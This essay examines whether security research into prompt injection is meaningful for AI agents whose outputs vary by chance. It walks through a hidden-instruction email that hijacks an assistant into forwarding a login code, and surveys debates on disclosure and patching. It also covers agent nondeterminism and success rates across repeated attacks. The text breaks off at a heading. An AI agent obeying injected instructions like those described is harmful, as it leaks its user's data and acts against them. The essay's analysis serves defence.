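# Is vulnerability research meaningful for stochastic AI agents?

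## What is a vulnerability, and what is a stochastic agent?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output causes actions such as sending email or running code. Agents are stochastic, meaning their outputs vary by chance between runs on the same input. Vulnerability research is the search for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit in a system, usually so that the system's makers can fix them. Security researchers developed their methods on ordinary software, where the same input nearly always gives the same result. With an agent, an attack may succeed on one run and fail on the next, and a defence that stops one wording of an attack may miss another. Researchers disagree about how much of the older practice still applies under these conditions.

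### An email that carries an instruction

For example, an assistant might be able to read a user's email and send messages. An attacker who knows the user's address starts a login to one of the user's accounts, and the account provider emails the user a one-time code. The attacker also sends the user a message that looks like an invoice. White text on the message's white background tells any assistant that reads it to forward the newest login code to an outside address. Later, the user asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail.

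*Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) divides such an assistant into three parts. The language model takes in and produces text, and has no direct access to the mailbox. The framework is an ordinary program around the model that assembles its input and carries out the actions its output calls for. The email service stores the messages and sends new ones.

The user's request goes to the model, which responds with a tool call, a structured piece of text that names a tool and gives its inputs. Here, the call is a search for today's messages. The framework runs the search through the email service and adds the text of the returned messages to the model's input, including the white text in the false invoice. The model then produces more text. If that text is a summary, the attack has failed. If it is a call to the send tool, with the login code in the body and the outside address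 as recipient, the framework executes it like any other call, the message leaves from the user's own account, and the attacker enters the code.

Wu and colleagues write the model's input at each step as four components: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, the mailbox content the agent has retrieved so far, and the list of tools. The attacker controls only a piece of the mailbox content, and uses no stolen password or malware on the user's machine. The permissions the user has granted limit the damage, so an assistant that couldn't send anything out could not have forwarded the code. Wu and colleagues tested 63 real email applications with crafted messages and hijacked every one.

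Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, gives a similar example, in which a cheerful note asks the assistant to forward its owner's password reset emails and then delete them. Willison considers email a difficult case because one tool combines private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out. *Agentic Email*, an article on the same danger, adds that a mailbox is worth attacking because many services reset passwords by email, so whoever controls the inbox can often take over the owner's other accounts.

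### Why two runs differ

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to pick one token at random, which is called sampling. It then adds that token to the input and repeats the process. Suppose that after the false invoice, the model assigns 80% to a token that begins a summary and 20% to a token that begins a call to the send tool. About one in five runs on the same email would then start towards the harmful action.

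The temperature setting sharpens or flattens those probabilities. The software divides every score by the temperature before converting the scores to probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the odds in the example stay at four to one. At 0.5, they become sixteen to one, so the send tool's share falls from 20% to about 6%. At 2, they shrink to two to one. At 0, the software always takes the most probable token, which should remove chance.

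In practice it does not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of the remaining variation to other people's traffic. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds up numbers, and the order matters because computers store numbers with limited precision. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, whereas doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny discrepancy can change which one ranks first. The post also shows how an operator can remove this variation by redesigning the calculations, but an outside researcher who rents access to a model cannot do this. The researcher may not even be able to set the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release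 notes* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5, launched on 7 October, can return an error when a request tries to set it.

A chatbot's answer is one passage of text, while an agent's run is a long chain of them, in which each tool call brings back new material for the next step. The chances of two runs matching at each step multiply along the chain. *Agentic Security* (2026) bounds the probability that two runs agree on every decision at κᴸ, where L is the number of sampled decisions in a run and κ is the largest chance that any one of them comes out the same way twice. With κ at 0.99, two runs of 50 decisions match throughout at most 61% of the time, and two runs of 500 decisions less than 1% of the time. Lowering the temperature raises κ slightly, but removing decisions from the chain has a far larger effect.

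*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) supports this with 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 programming tasks, ten per task in each of twelve configurations. Two runs of the same agent on the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of their length. For one agent, lowering the temperature from the default to 0 only delayed the divergence, moving the median from the fifth token to the 56th. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model produced the same 93 tokens of reasoning about a change to a web framework, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the agent looked in a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched a whole directory, found the right place and completed the task.

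Individual runs in this experiment diverged almost immediately, but each agent's overall success rate stayed within a narrow band, which is a reason to be cautious about concluding that agents are simply erratic. The share of the 500 tasks that an agent solved differed by only 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst runs. Bjarnason and colleagues consider that a large difference, and it is large for anyone trying to detect a two-point improvement.

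Some parts of a run also vary more than others. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times each on 19 office-type tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender, at a temperature of 1. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sequence of tools scored 0.87 and the details passed to the tools 0.69. The final written answers matched word for word in fewer than 5% of comparisons. Agreement on the details was 0.52 for vague requests and 0.72 for clearly specified tasks. The email assistant's security depends on whether the send tool runs and which address it receives, and hardly at all on the wording of the summary. Yagubyan's figures suggest that choices of tool, at least, are fairly stable. However, the tasks contained no attacker, and the models (GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 among them) are well behind those of late 2026.

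### Why the model cannot tell whose words it is reading

Chance explains why the attack sometimes fails, but not why it can work at all. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 piece by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains this by comparing the attack with an older one, SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a careless web shop pastes whatever a customer types into its search box straight into an SQL command, an attacker can type something that the database executes as part of the command. The fix is a parameterised query, which sends the database the command and the customer's text separately, so that no text typed into the search box can become a command.

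A language model has no second channel of this kind. The system prompt, the user's request and the false invoice all reach it as one sequence of tokens, and all it does is predict the next token. Developers can put markers around the email text, or train the model to give more weight to instructions from the developer and the user. Both reduce the risk, but the underlying technology, as David C points out, still does not distinguish instructions from data.

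Forbidding an agent to act on anything it reads would make it much less useful. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent asked to summarise an issue on a software project's web page. The page shows that the issue depends on another one, and the agent usefully summarises both. An agent also has to act on a tool's documentation, which is outside text, to learn how to use the tool. An attack differs from these cases in where the new instruction came from and how far it departs from the task, and current agents have poor means of determining either.

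The false invoice is an indirect prompt injection, an attack that someone other than the user writes and hides in content the agent reads. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also calls this "agent hijacking". The text or file the attacker plants is called the payload. In a direct prompt injection, the person typing to the model writes the overriding text, as when a customer tells a shop's chatbot to ignore the shop's rules. A jailbreak is a prompt a user writes to make a model produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. The attacker in a jailbreak is therefore the user, who was the victim in the email case.

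### How the routine works for ordinary software

Suppose a researcher types a fragment of SQL into the careless web shop's search box and gets a list of customers instead of products. The researcher tries it again, gets the same list and writes down the steps. The next step is normally coordinated disclosure, which means reporting the flaw privately to those who can fix it, here the company that makes the shop software, and publishing after an agreed time. Some companies run a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reports that meet its rules. Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses. The competition that CAISI helped to analyse was red teaming of agents, open to the public.

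An engineer at the software company follows the researcher's steps and sees the customer list too. The flaw then gets a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, a public catalogue that lets everyone refer to the same problem by the same name. The organisations that assign the numbers are often the makers of the affected products. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), each record must name at least one affected product and should name the versions that contain a fix. The numbering organisation can also add a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) at the time of disclosure, as CVE board members explained on the podcast We Speak CVE. The company switches to parameterised queries and ships the patch. The researcher types the old fragment into the new version and no longer sees the customer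 list. Anyone who runs the software can check their version against the record to see whether they need to update.

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. It also describes a vulnerability as conditions or behaviour that allow the violation of a security policy, written or unwritten. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting form, uses the wider term "flaw" for any conditions or behaviours that let an AI system violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A jailbreak that produces abusive text is therefore a flaw even if no security policy covers it. The leaked login code is a loss of confidentiality, so it also fits the narrower CVE definition. The CVE rules forbid the organisations that assign CVE numbers from deciding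 a case solely on the basis that the technology is AI, and the reports from Wu and colleagues led to 16 CVE numbers.

The dispute over futility is about flaws in AI agents themselves, not about agents used to find flaws in other software. The two subjects are easy to mix up because both involve agents, attacks and randomness. *Agentic Security* deals with agents that probe conventional programs for flaws. Two customers of one such system re-ran a scan on unchanged code and got different numbers of findings. That is a nuisance, but the flaws the scan reports are ordinary software flaws, and the usual routine can handle them.

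### Four assumptions behind the routine

The web shop's flaw went smoothly from discovery to repair because the correct behaviour was defined, the trigger was reproducible, the affected version could be identified and the fix removed the flaw. Each of these conditions is harder to meet with an agent.

The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which assigns CVE numbers for software around the Erlang programming language, will assign one only if the problem violates the product's intended security model. Everyone agrees that a product search should never return customer records, but the correct behaviour for an email agent depends on its current task. Forwarding a login code is a leak if a stranger's message prompts it, but helpful if the user asks for it. The test assistant in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) was instructed to send emails "when appropriate", judged partly by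 common norms of communication. That instruction is reasonable, but it is hard to check a bug report against it. Christodorescu and colleagues argue more generally that the right set of permissions for an agent does not exist until the user has typed the request.

When a trigger is reproducible, the company's engineer can confirm a report by following the steps once. With the false invoice, a single harmless summary is little evidence against the report, so the engineer has to send the same message repeatedly and count how often the attack works.

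The affected version of the shop software has a number, and researchers can still test old copies. An agent's behaviour depends on its model, framework, system prompt and tools together, and any of them can change without the others. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to repair a flaw they need to know the model, its version, the product or interface the reporter used, and the reporter's location. Most of the reporting forms the team surveyed either collect only the model's name or leave the other details to free text. Developers also withdraw old versions. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic gave two months' notice that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its programming interface. Once the model was retired, researchers would no longer be able to check old findings about it there.

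The parameterised query blocked every possible SQL fragment, including those nobody had thought of. A filter that detects the hidden sentence in the false invoice blocks only that sentence, and David C warns that an attacker can rephrase it in infinitely many ways.

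## Why do some researchers call the hunt futile?

Reporting an attack to a vendor protects hardly anyone if the vendor's filter then catches only that wording. Michael Bargury, whose team at the security company Zenity breaks into commercial AI agents, made this argument in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (29 April 2025). AI companies had begun asking researchers to report successful injections privately, like ordinary software flaws. Bargury applauded the programmes but objected to the implication that responsible researchers stay silent in public. Private reporting makes sense while a vendor prepares a fix, but Bargury thinks prompt injection cannot be fixed.

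Suppose the vendor of the email assistant receives a report of the false invoice, blocks its hidden sentence and declares the problem fixed. According to Bargury, another prompt that works will surface, often on the same day. Users are now worse informed, because "fixed" leads them to think the danger has passed, while an attacker with a new wording can still do anything the assistant can do for its owner. Bargury regards this exposure as a trade-off between power and risk, which vendors choose and users have to live with. OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Computer Use, which can work a browser or a whole computer, are at the powerful end. The essay argues that organisations cannot judge such a trade-off until somebody shows them vividly what can go wrong, as a published injection does.

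Bargury would handle injections the way the industry handles malware. Malicious programs are a permanent risk on any computer that runs whatever its owner installs, so nobody reports each new variant to Microsoft or Apple as a vulnerability in the operating system. Researchers publish the variant's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, as soon as they can, and nobody claims that blocking one hash fixes malware. The comparison supports the claim that blocking individual injections is futile, but it is a weaker argument for publishing them. A hash helps defenders recognise a file without showing anyone how to build it, whereas an injection is plain text, so publishing it also gives attackers a working copy.

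The essay makes an exception for architecture. Vendors sometimes take a risk without realising it, and Bargury still wants researchers to disclose those mistakes. A report that the email assistant can write to any address while reading strangers' messages would qualify, but a report of one white-text sentence would not. Bargury developed the distinction that July in Zenity Labs' *Why Aren't We Making Any Progress In Security From AI*, which separates "soft boundaries", the rules that developers train or ask a model to follow, from "hard boundaries", ordinary code that makes an action impossible. Salesforce's Einstein assistant, for example, displayed retrieved customer records in a fixed panel and did not feed them back to the language model, so instructions hidden in a record could not affect the model. Hard boundaries also make agents less useful, and Bargury observed vendors removing them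 under market pressure.

Bargury kept looking for injections. *Pwn the Enterprise* (2025), a summary of talks Bargury's team gave that August, describes hijacks of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot Studio, the coding tool Cursor and, for users who had enabled an additional action, Einstein. The team had reported these to the vendors. The ChatGPT and Copilot Studio entries are marked "fixed (injection we used no longer works)", with bounties of $1,111 and $8,000 respectively. Attacks the team had shown on Microsoft Copilot a year earlier still worked. Bargury's case is therefore narrower than "futile" suggests, because it is only against treating each injection as a repairable vulnerability and leaves plenty of reason to look for injections.

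### Patching a brain

*The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, a post by Sander Schulhoff, argues that models can't be fixed the way ordinary software can: "you can patch a bug, but you can't patch a brain." Schulhoff runs HackAPrompt, a series of public competitions in attacking language models, the first of which collected more than 600,000 attack prompts. Schulhoff says a developer who fixes a bug in code can be 99.99% sure it is gone, while one who fixes a model can be equally sure the problem remains. The percentages are rhetorical, but Schulhoff also gives an example. A researcher reported a prompt injection in Perplexity's Comet browser, and the company announced a patch, but the attack still worked. It also worked after a second report and patch.

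Schulhoff also thinks agents are harder to protect than chatbots, because a developer can train a chatbot never to discuss bombs but cannot usefully train an email agent never to send messages.

Schulhoff therefore concludes that offensive red-teaming research is almost entirely useless, because everyone already knows that every new model can be broken. The post makes an exception for developers who want to know the worst their own models can do. It also tells companies to test the layer that connects a model to other software, where they may find badly set permissions or code running without isolation. This advice resembles Bargury's exception for architecture. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, likewise criticise the field for concentrating on flaws in models and overlooking the systems around them. Thacker (2025), in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*,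 argues that the bug is usually in what the application lets an injection do.

The machine-learning researcher Javier Rando made a related complaint about academic work in an April 2025 post for ICLR Blogposts. Rando argued that jailbreak papers had turned into a contest for slightly higher success rates. Once a developer has patched an attack, researchers learn very little from a paper showing that a small variation still works, because they already know that such patches leave the underlying weakness in place. Rando still saw value in research that reveals a new way for models to fail, breaks a defence its makers call robust, or examines a new kind of system, such as agents. Colleagues replied that even incremental work trains people who may later find something important, and that deployed systems are getting more robust. Rando largely accepted both points, but attributed most of the improvement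 to closed products with many components and noted that people had still broken all of them in some way. The complaint is about the scientific value of another jailbreak, which a company running the affected model might still want to hear about.

### Official and mathematical versions

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre is about as pessimistic as Bargury about a complete fix. David C contrasts the problem with SQL injection and compares it instead to a "confused deputy", a program with special privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is, in David C's phrase, an "inherently confusable deputy". Designers should therefore assume that an attacker may be able to use every tool the model can call.

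David C still advises defenders to limit the agent's actions with ordinary code, make injections less likely to work, and keep good logs. Attackers will probably need several tries to refine an injection, and their failed attempts may give them away. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it should consider not using a language model for that job. SQL injection peaked around 2010, and it took a decade of breaches before better defaults made it rare. David C fears a similar wave of breaches from prompt injection, and sees a good chance that no equivalent remedy will ever arrive.

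OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) concedes the same point about the company's own browser, which has a built-in agent. It says that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". A vendor has little to gain from exaggerating this, so the admission deserves more weight than the post's optimism about managing the risk. Seven months earlier, as Bargury recalls, a speaker taking questions at an OpenAI conference thought that research under way could solve the problem completely. But *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, by the security writer Daniel Miessler, reports a conversation from the same year in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected a solution to need a fundamental advance in computer science.

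OpenAI's practical conclusion is the opposite of Schulhoff's. It calls finding attacks "a necessary prerequisite" for building defences, and trained a language model to look for attacks. In one that the model found, a planted email made an agent send the user's chief executive a resignation letter when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI used the attack to strengthen the agent's defences.

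In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a stronger argument than any of these by adapting a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel proved that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement. Vassilev treats an AI system's guardrails as a finite set of rules about which prompts to accept, and proves that for every such set, some prompt will get past it. A developer can add a rule against that prompt, but the set is still finite, so the theorem still applies and another prompt will get through, however many rules the developer adds this way.

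According to NIST, the result means that a way around the rules always exists and "it's just a matter of finding it". But the proof does not show how long finding it takes, and an attack that takes a century to find is no practical danger. The theorem also covers only rules for prompts, not limits on which actions an agent can take. When IEEE Security & Privacy published Vassilev's article in May 2026, NIST presented the proof as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems, which is hard unless someone keeps finding attacks.

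### What the Hackers' Almanack attacked

DEF CON is a large annual hacker conference in Las Vegas. Its first *Hackers' Almanack*, published with the University of Chicago in February 2025, has a chapter called "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit". The title sounds like Schulhoff's, but the argument differs. The chapter's main author, Sven Cattell, leads the conference's AI Village and had just run a public exercise there. Nearly 500 people looked for flaws in AI models, and 48 of them shared $7,850 in bounties. Cattell objects that nobody has properly written down what the models are supposed to do. Developers describe their models in model cards, but most of these are too fragmentary for an outsider to judge whether a surprising output breaks a rule. Red teaming then consists only of running a set of tests and reporting the scores. No set of tests can cover every input, and even a large company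 lacks the resources to build one for every use. The Almanack's editors add that "a collection of great hacks" has not made systems secure.

Cattell proposes organising the hunt better. Developers would first state a model's intended uses and restrictions in model cards designed to support outside reports, and the field would agree on standard formats for tests. Disclosure programmes, adapted from ordinary software, would then accept reports of flaws in both the models and the tests. Reporters would have to prove statistically that a safeguard is too easy to break in a situation the developer has declared in scope. Axios, in *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* (2025), summarised the proposal as tracking flaws the way the CVE system does. The editors also want developers to design systems for security from the start instead of relying on attacking and patching them.

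Cattell accepts that language models will always have exploitable vulnerabilities and aims to make any break "expensive and short lived". Somebody has to keep finding breaks to know whether that is happening. In an appendix to the Almanack, the security expert Adam Shostack is more doubtful about one part of the plan, coordinated disclosure. Publishing a flaw in Windows early endangers every company that runs Windows, which is the usual reason for telling Microsoft first. Shostack notes that with many uses of AI, a flaw affects only the organisation that runs the system, so the case for coordinated disclosure may be different.

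### Three claims inside the argument

Assembled from its strongest parts, the futility argument runs as follows:

1. A language model cannot reliably separate its owner's instructions from instructions in the text it reads.
2. No patch to the model or its filters therefore stops every injection; each patch stops only some wordings.
3. Attackers can always find another wording, quickly and cheaply.
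4. Finding and blocking one injection therefore leaves attackers about as able to hijack the agent as they were before.
5. The purpose of finding an injection is to make hijacking harder.
6. Hunting for single injections is therefore futile.

The argument depends on the claims that no patch will fix the vulnerability and that attackers will not run out of ways to exploit it. People often add that outcomes vary from run to run, so one successful attack proves little. The statement that agents are too unpredictable to secure combines all three claims, but each can be true when the other two are false.

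If a company forgets to delete a test password from one of its five servers, and visitors land on a server at random, the password works about one time in five. The outcome varies by chance, but there is only one password, and deleting it closes the hole. The careless web shop had an endless supply of attacks, since countless SQL fragments would work there, but each worked every time and one repair stopped them all. A hole can also be unfixable without varying by chance or allowing many attacks. If a door lock's factory code is burned into a chip that nobody can rewrite, the code works every time and is the only way in, but the maker cannot patch the locks it has sold.

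The web shop also shows a gap in Schulhoff's favourite illustration, the number of possible prompts. Schulhoff puts that number at one followed by a million zeros for a model like GPT-5. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a prompt of 200,000 tokens would give exactly that figure. A filter that catches 99% of attacks removes only two of those zeros. But almost all of those prompts are gibberish, and the count does not measure how many of the rest would hijack anything or how long an attacker would need to find one. The number of possible SQL fragments is also enormous, and that did not prevent a complete fix.

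*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) gives a better reason to expect a ready supply. It draws on earlier findings that inputs which fool a model lie in large continuous regions, and that the regions of different models can overlap. An attacker who has found one such input would then have many others close by, which fits Bargury's remark about same-day replacements. The paper concludes that testing all such inputs may be infeasible.

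Bargury's argument needs both the claim that no complete fix exists and the claim that the supply of attacks is endless. If a complete fix existed, private reporting would give the vendor time to make it, however many attacks there were. If there were few attacks, the vendor could block them one at a time. The argument doesn't depend on chance, and the April essay doesn't discuss randomness. The July essay calls soft boundaries "stochastic" in the sense that a boundary learned from data works most of the time but always has a counterexample somewhere. If an operator removed the variation between runs, as Thinking Machines showed is possible, the false invoice would hijack the assistant either every time or never, and an attacker whose invoice never worked would rewrite it.

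None of the other writers relies on the chance claim either. Cattell comes closest by asking for statistical proof, which assumes that a report can supply it. Anyone who uses the claim to dismiss a reported attack also has to accept that a run in which the attack failed proves just as little. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher whom Willison quoted in December 2025, warns that companies drop human checks on agents because "it worked last time" and so mistake the absence of a successful attack for security.

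One can grant the no-fix and endless-supply claims without accepting the conclusion. *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC* (Miessler, 2025) answers an essay by Disesdi Susanna Cox, who starts from nearly the same premises as Bargury and argues for secrecy. Cox reasons that because nobody can patch these attacks and their variations are close to infinite, each published prompt gives attackers a start without helping defenders. Miessler agrees that no complete fix exists but replies that a defence which stops 50 to 90% of attacks is still worth having, and that defenders need to see real attacks to build one. This challenges the fourth step of the argument, which treats a partial defence as hardly better than none. Bargury would dispute the fifth step, since the purpose of an injection in the April essay is to show people a risk.

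Each claim would need different evidence to overturn it. The claim about chance would be weaker if researchers ran the same payload many times against the same version of an agent and another team got a similar success rate. The finding would then be informative, even though no single run is. If rates varied widely between teams for no apparent reason, that would support the claim.

The best empirical evidence against the no-fix claim would be a defence that leaves an agent useful and stops attackers from hijacking it, even when they know the defence and have ample time. A proof covering every possible input would be better still. Bargury and Schulhoff already accept that changes outside the model can close some holes, so it remains open how much useful work an agent can do behind such protection. A patch that also stops attacks its makers had never seen would weaken the fourth step of the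 argument, but it would not refute the no-fix claim.

The endless-supply claim is about how much effort it takes to find new attacks, so neither a count of possible prompts nor Vassilev's proof can settle it. Bargury supports the claim of same-day replacement by appealing to what any AI security researcher would say. The endless-supply claim would look weaker if skilled attackers needed more attempts, time or money for each new success after every round of repairs, or if separate teams kept finding the same few attacks. If attackers kept finding replacements within a day with no more effort or money, Bargury would be right about the supply.

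## Does randomness make a flaw less real?

Some serious flaws in ordinary software take luck to exploit, so its makers have long faced the same problem as makers of AI agents. An attack may work on one run and fail on the next, and a sceptic can then call the success a fluke.

### An attack that needs about 10,000 tries

Administrators use the program OpenSSH to log in to servers remotely. Anyone who connects has a fixed time to log in, 120 seconds by default. When the time runs out, an alarm interrupts the program, whatever it is doing, and runs code that logs the timeout. *regreSSHion* (2024), an advisory from the security company Qualys, reports that this code could request memory while the interrupted program was halfway through reorganising it. An attacker who gets the interruption to land at exactly that moment can take full control of the server without a password. Programmers call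 this a race condition because the result depends on the exact timing of separate events. Developers had fixed the same flaw in 2006 and accidentally brought it back in October 2020. As far as Qualys knew, nobody had ever exploited the original.

Qualys' researchers sent the server all but the last byte of a large login key, waited almost the full two minutes and sent the last byte just before the alarm. The alarm nearly always interrupted the server's processing of the key at a harmless point, but on a 2024 version of Debian Linux, it interrupted at an exploitable point about once in 10,000 tries. The server accepted 100 connections every two minutes, so this took three to four hours on average. The researchers also had to guess where the relevant library was in memory, because operating systems load the parts of a program at random addresses to keep attackers from finding the code they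 want to misuse. This system always put the library at one of two addresses, so guessing doubled the average time to between six and eight hours.

The odds depended partly on the researchers' skill, so their early failures didn't show that the flaw was harmless. Their first attempts against a version from 2005 never succeeded, and a later one succeeded only after about a month. Once they learned to adjust their timing to the server's responses, success took about a week. The same method failed against the 2024 version until they found a new way to measure how long the server took to read a key. They also arranged the server's memory so that each try had 27 chances to hit instead of one.

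OpenSSH's developers took the finding seriously even though the attack nearly always fails. Qualys told them about the flaw, CVE-2024-6387, on 19 May 2024. The developers fixed it on 6 June by moving the risky work out of the alarm code, and the coordinated release followed on 1 July. By then, Qualys had working attacks only for 32-bit systems and had paused work on one for the 64-bit systems that most servers run. Qualys' *Remote Unauthenticated Code Execution Vulnerability in OpenSSH Server (regreSSHion)* (2024) lists about 700,000 vulnerable internet-facing servers among the company's customers.

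Hardware attacks can also depend on chance. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip, and the attacker has to hope that a useful bit is among them.

CVSS, the standard severity score, gives a somewhat lower score to an attack that needs luck. In version 3.1, as the Eclipse Foundation explains, "attack complexity" is low if the attack code works every time, and high if it needs preparation or several attempts, for example to win a race. Analysts at NIST raised one flaw's complexity from low to high, giving the reason as "Race Condition identified". Version 4.0 records a race under a separate heading, "attack requirements". Checkmarx, a software security company, scores regreSSHion at 8.1 under version 3.1 and 9.2 under version 4.0. If its complexity were low and everything else stayed the same, its version 3.1 score would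 be 9.8, so needing thousands of tries lowers the score by only 1.7 points. Because the complexity rating has just two values, an attack that works half the time can get the same score as one that works once in 10,000 tries.

### How small chances add up

Suppose the false invoice hijacks the email assistant with probability p on each attempt. This is the one-shot rate. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no effect on the others, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. The k-attempt rate, the chance that at least one of them succeeds, is therefore:

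1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 8%, the chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.92¹⁰, or about 43%, so the attacker has about a 57% chance of succeeding at least once. After 50 attempts, that chance is about 98%. For regreSSHion, p is roughly 0.0001, so the attacker has about a 1% chance of succeeding in the 100 tries that fit into two minutes, and about a 63% chance in 10,000 tries. The formula is only a rough guide for agents because real attempts are not fully independent. A message that works on one mailbox may never work on another.

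Repeating a request takes no technical skill. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) gives the example of an airline's customer-service agent that approves a refund in three of five identical attempts. At that rate, a customer who asks again after a refusal gets the refund within two attempts 84% of the time. The researchers count this as a security vulnerability even without an attacker, because the agent enforces the airline's policy inconsistently.

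An attacker can also send one payload to many people. If it has a 0.5% chance of working on each person, sending it to 10,000 people produces 50 victims on average. The average is the same even if the outcomes aren't independent, but the actual number can then be much further from 50. A user who tried the same message 100 times on their own assistant would have about a 61% chance of seeing no hijack, and might reasonably conclude that the assistant was safe.

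In practice, rate limits slow repeated attempts. Qualys needed about a week on the 2005 system, which accepted ten connections every ten minutes, to make roughly as many tries as it made in three to four hours on the 2024 system. A failed attempt can also use up an opportunity. On a 2006 version of Ubuntu Linux, failed attempts could freeze all ten available connections before the attacker got in. The attacker who sent the false invoice may have only one chance per victim, because login codes expire and the user may ask for only one summary that morning.

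Detection can matter more than either. David C points out that failed injections may give an attacker away. Suppose the defender notices a share d of failed attempts and blocks the attacker as soon as one is noticed. Each attempt then succeeds with probability p, is detected with probability d(1 − p), or leaves the attacker free to try again. The chance of eventually succeeding is p / (p + d(1 − p)). If p is 8% and the defender notices half of the failures, that chance is about 15%, however many attempts the attacker had planned. If the defender notices only one failure in 20, it rises to about 63%.

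Attackers who can open an account with the same email assistant can avoid some of this risk by testing payloads on their own mailbox and sending only those that work reliably there. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) automated this kind of selection for jailbreaks, keeping a prompt only if it produced a harmful response ten times out of ten, instead of once. The share of attacks that later passed ten checks in a row rose by 12 to 30 percentage points.

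### Would removing the randomness help?

An agent's runs can vary for reasons other than the random choice of tokens. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, list several, including the server's calculations, the documents and memories the framework adds to the model's input, timeouts and retries, and tool results.

The random picks are the easiest part to control. A computer generates them from a starting number, the seed, and the same seed gives the same picks. *CoRun* (2026) tested this on three models at a temperature of 0.6. With a fixed seed and a redesigned server, each of 32 prompts gave identical output whether it ran alone or in a batch of 32, although the outputs were at most eight tokens long. But a seed has no effect on the outside world, and Hydari and Iqbal point out that a web page can still change between runs. Repeating an agent's run exactly also requires saved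 copies of everything the tools returned.

Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random sampling of tokens but not the effect of batch size. Thinking Machines asked a Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the team changed the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout.

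Caching, like batching, can cause answers to vary. Servers often keep the work they did on the opening of one request and reuse it for another request that opens the same way. This changes how many tokens the server processes in one pass, which can change the result. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that answers could differ for this reason even when requests arrived one at a time. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which introduces a deterministic mode for the serving program SGLang, attributes the variation to both batching and caching.

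Deterministic output is slower to produce. In a test by Thinking Machines, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds normally and 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a server handling 11 requests at once. When one of them required deterministic output, all 11 had to use the slower calculations, and the server's total output fell by 56%. The paper suggests that this slowdown may be why operators mostly use deterministic modes for debugging and verification.

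Suppose the email assistant's operator makes the model deterministic despite the drawbacks. An engineer could then confirm a reported attack by replaying it once from saved inputs, which would be an improvement. But the model would still not separate instructions from data, so the assistant would be just as open to injection. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that determinism helps attackers in one respect, because an exploit that works once will work every time on the same input. However, other users' mailboxes hold different messages, so a payload that worked in the attacker's tests might still fail on some of them. The results would look much like chance to the attacker, who can't see those mailboxes.

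Joshi and colleagues also warn that testing a model once at temperature 0 can hide rare failures. If a harmful response has a 1% chance and the most probable response is safe, the test never shows the harmful one. A user who draws 16 responses at a normal temperature has about a 15% chance of seeing it. This is a good reason to test an agent at the settings it will run with. It is a weaker argument against determinism, since a truly deterministic system would never give the harmful response to that exact input.

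### How much evidence is enough?

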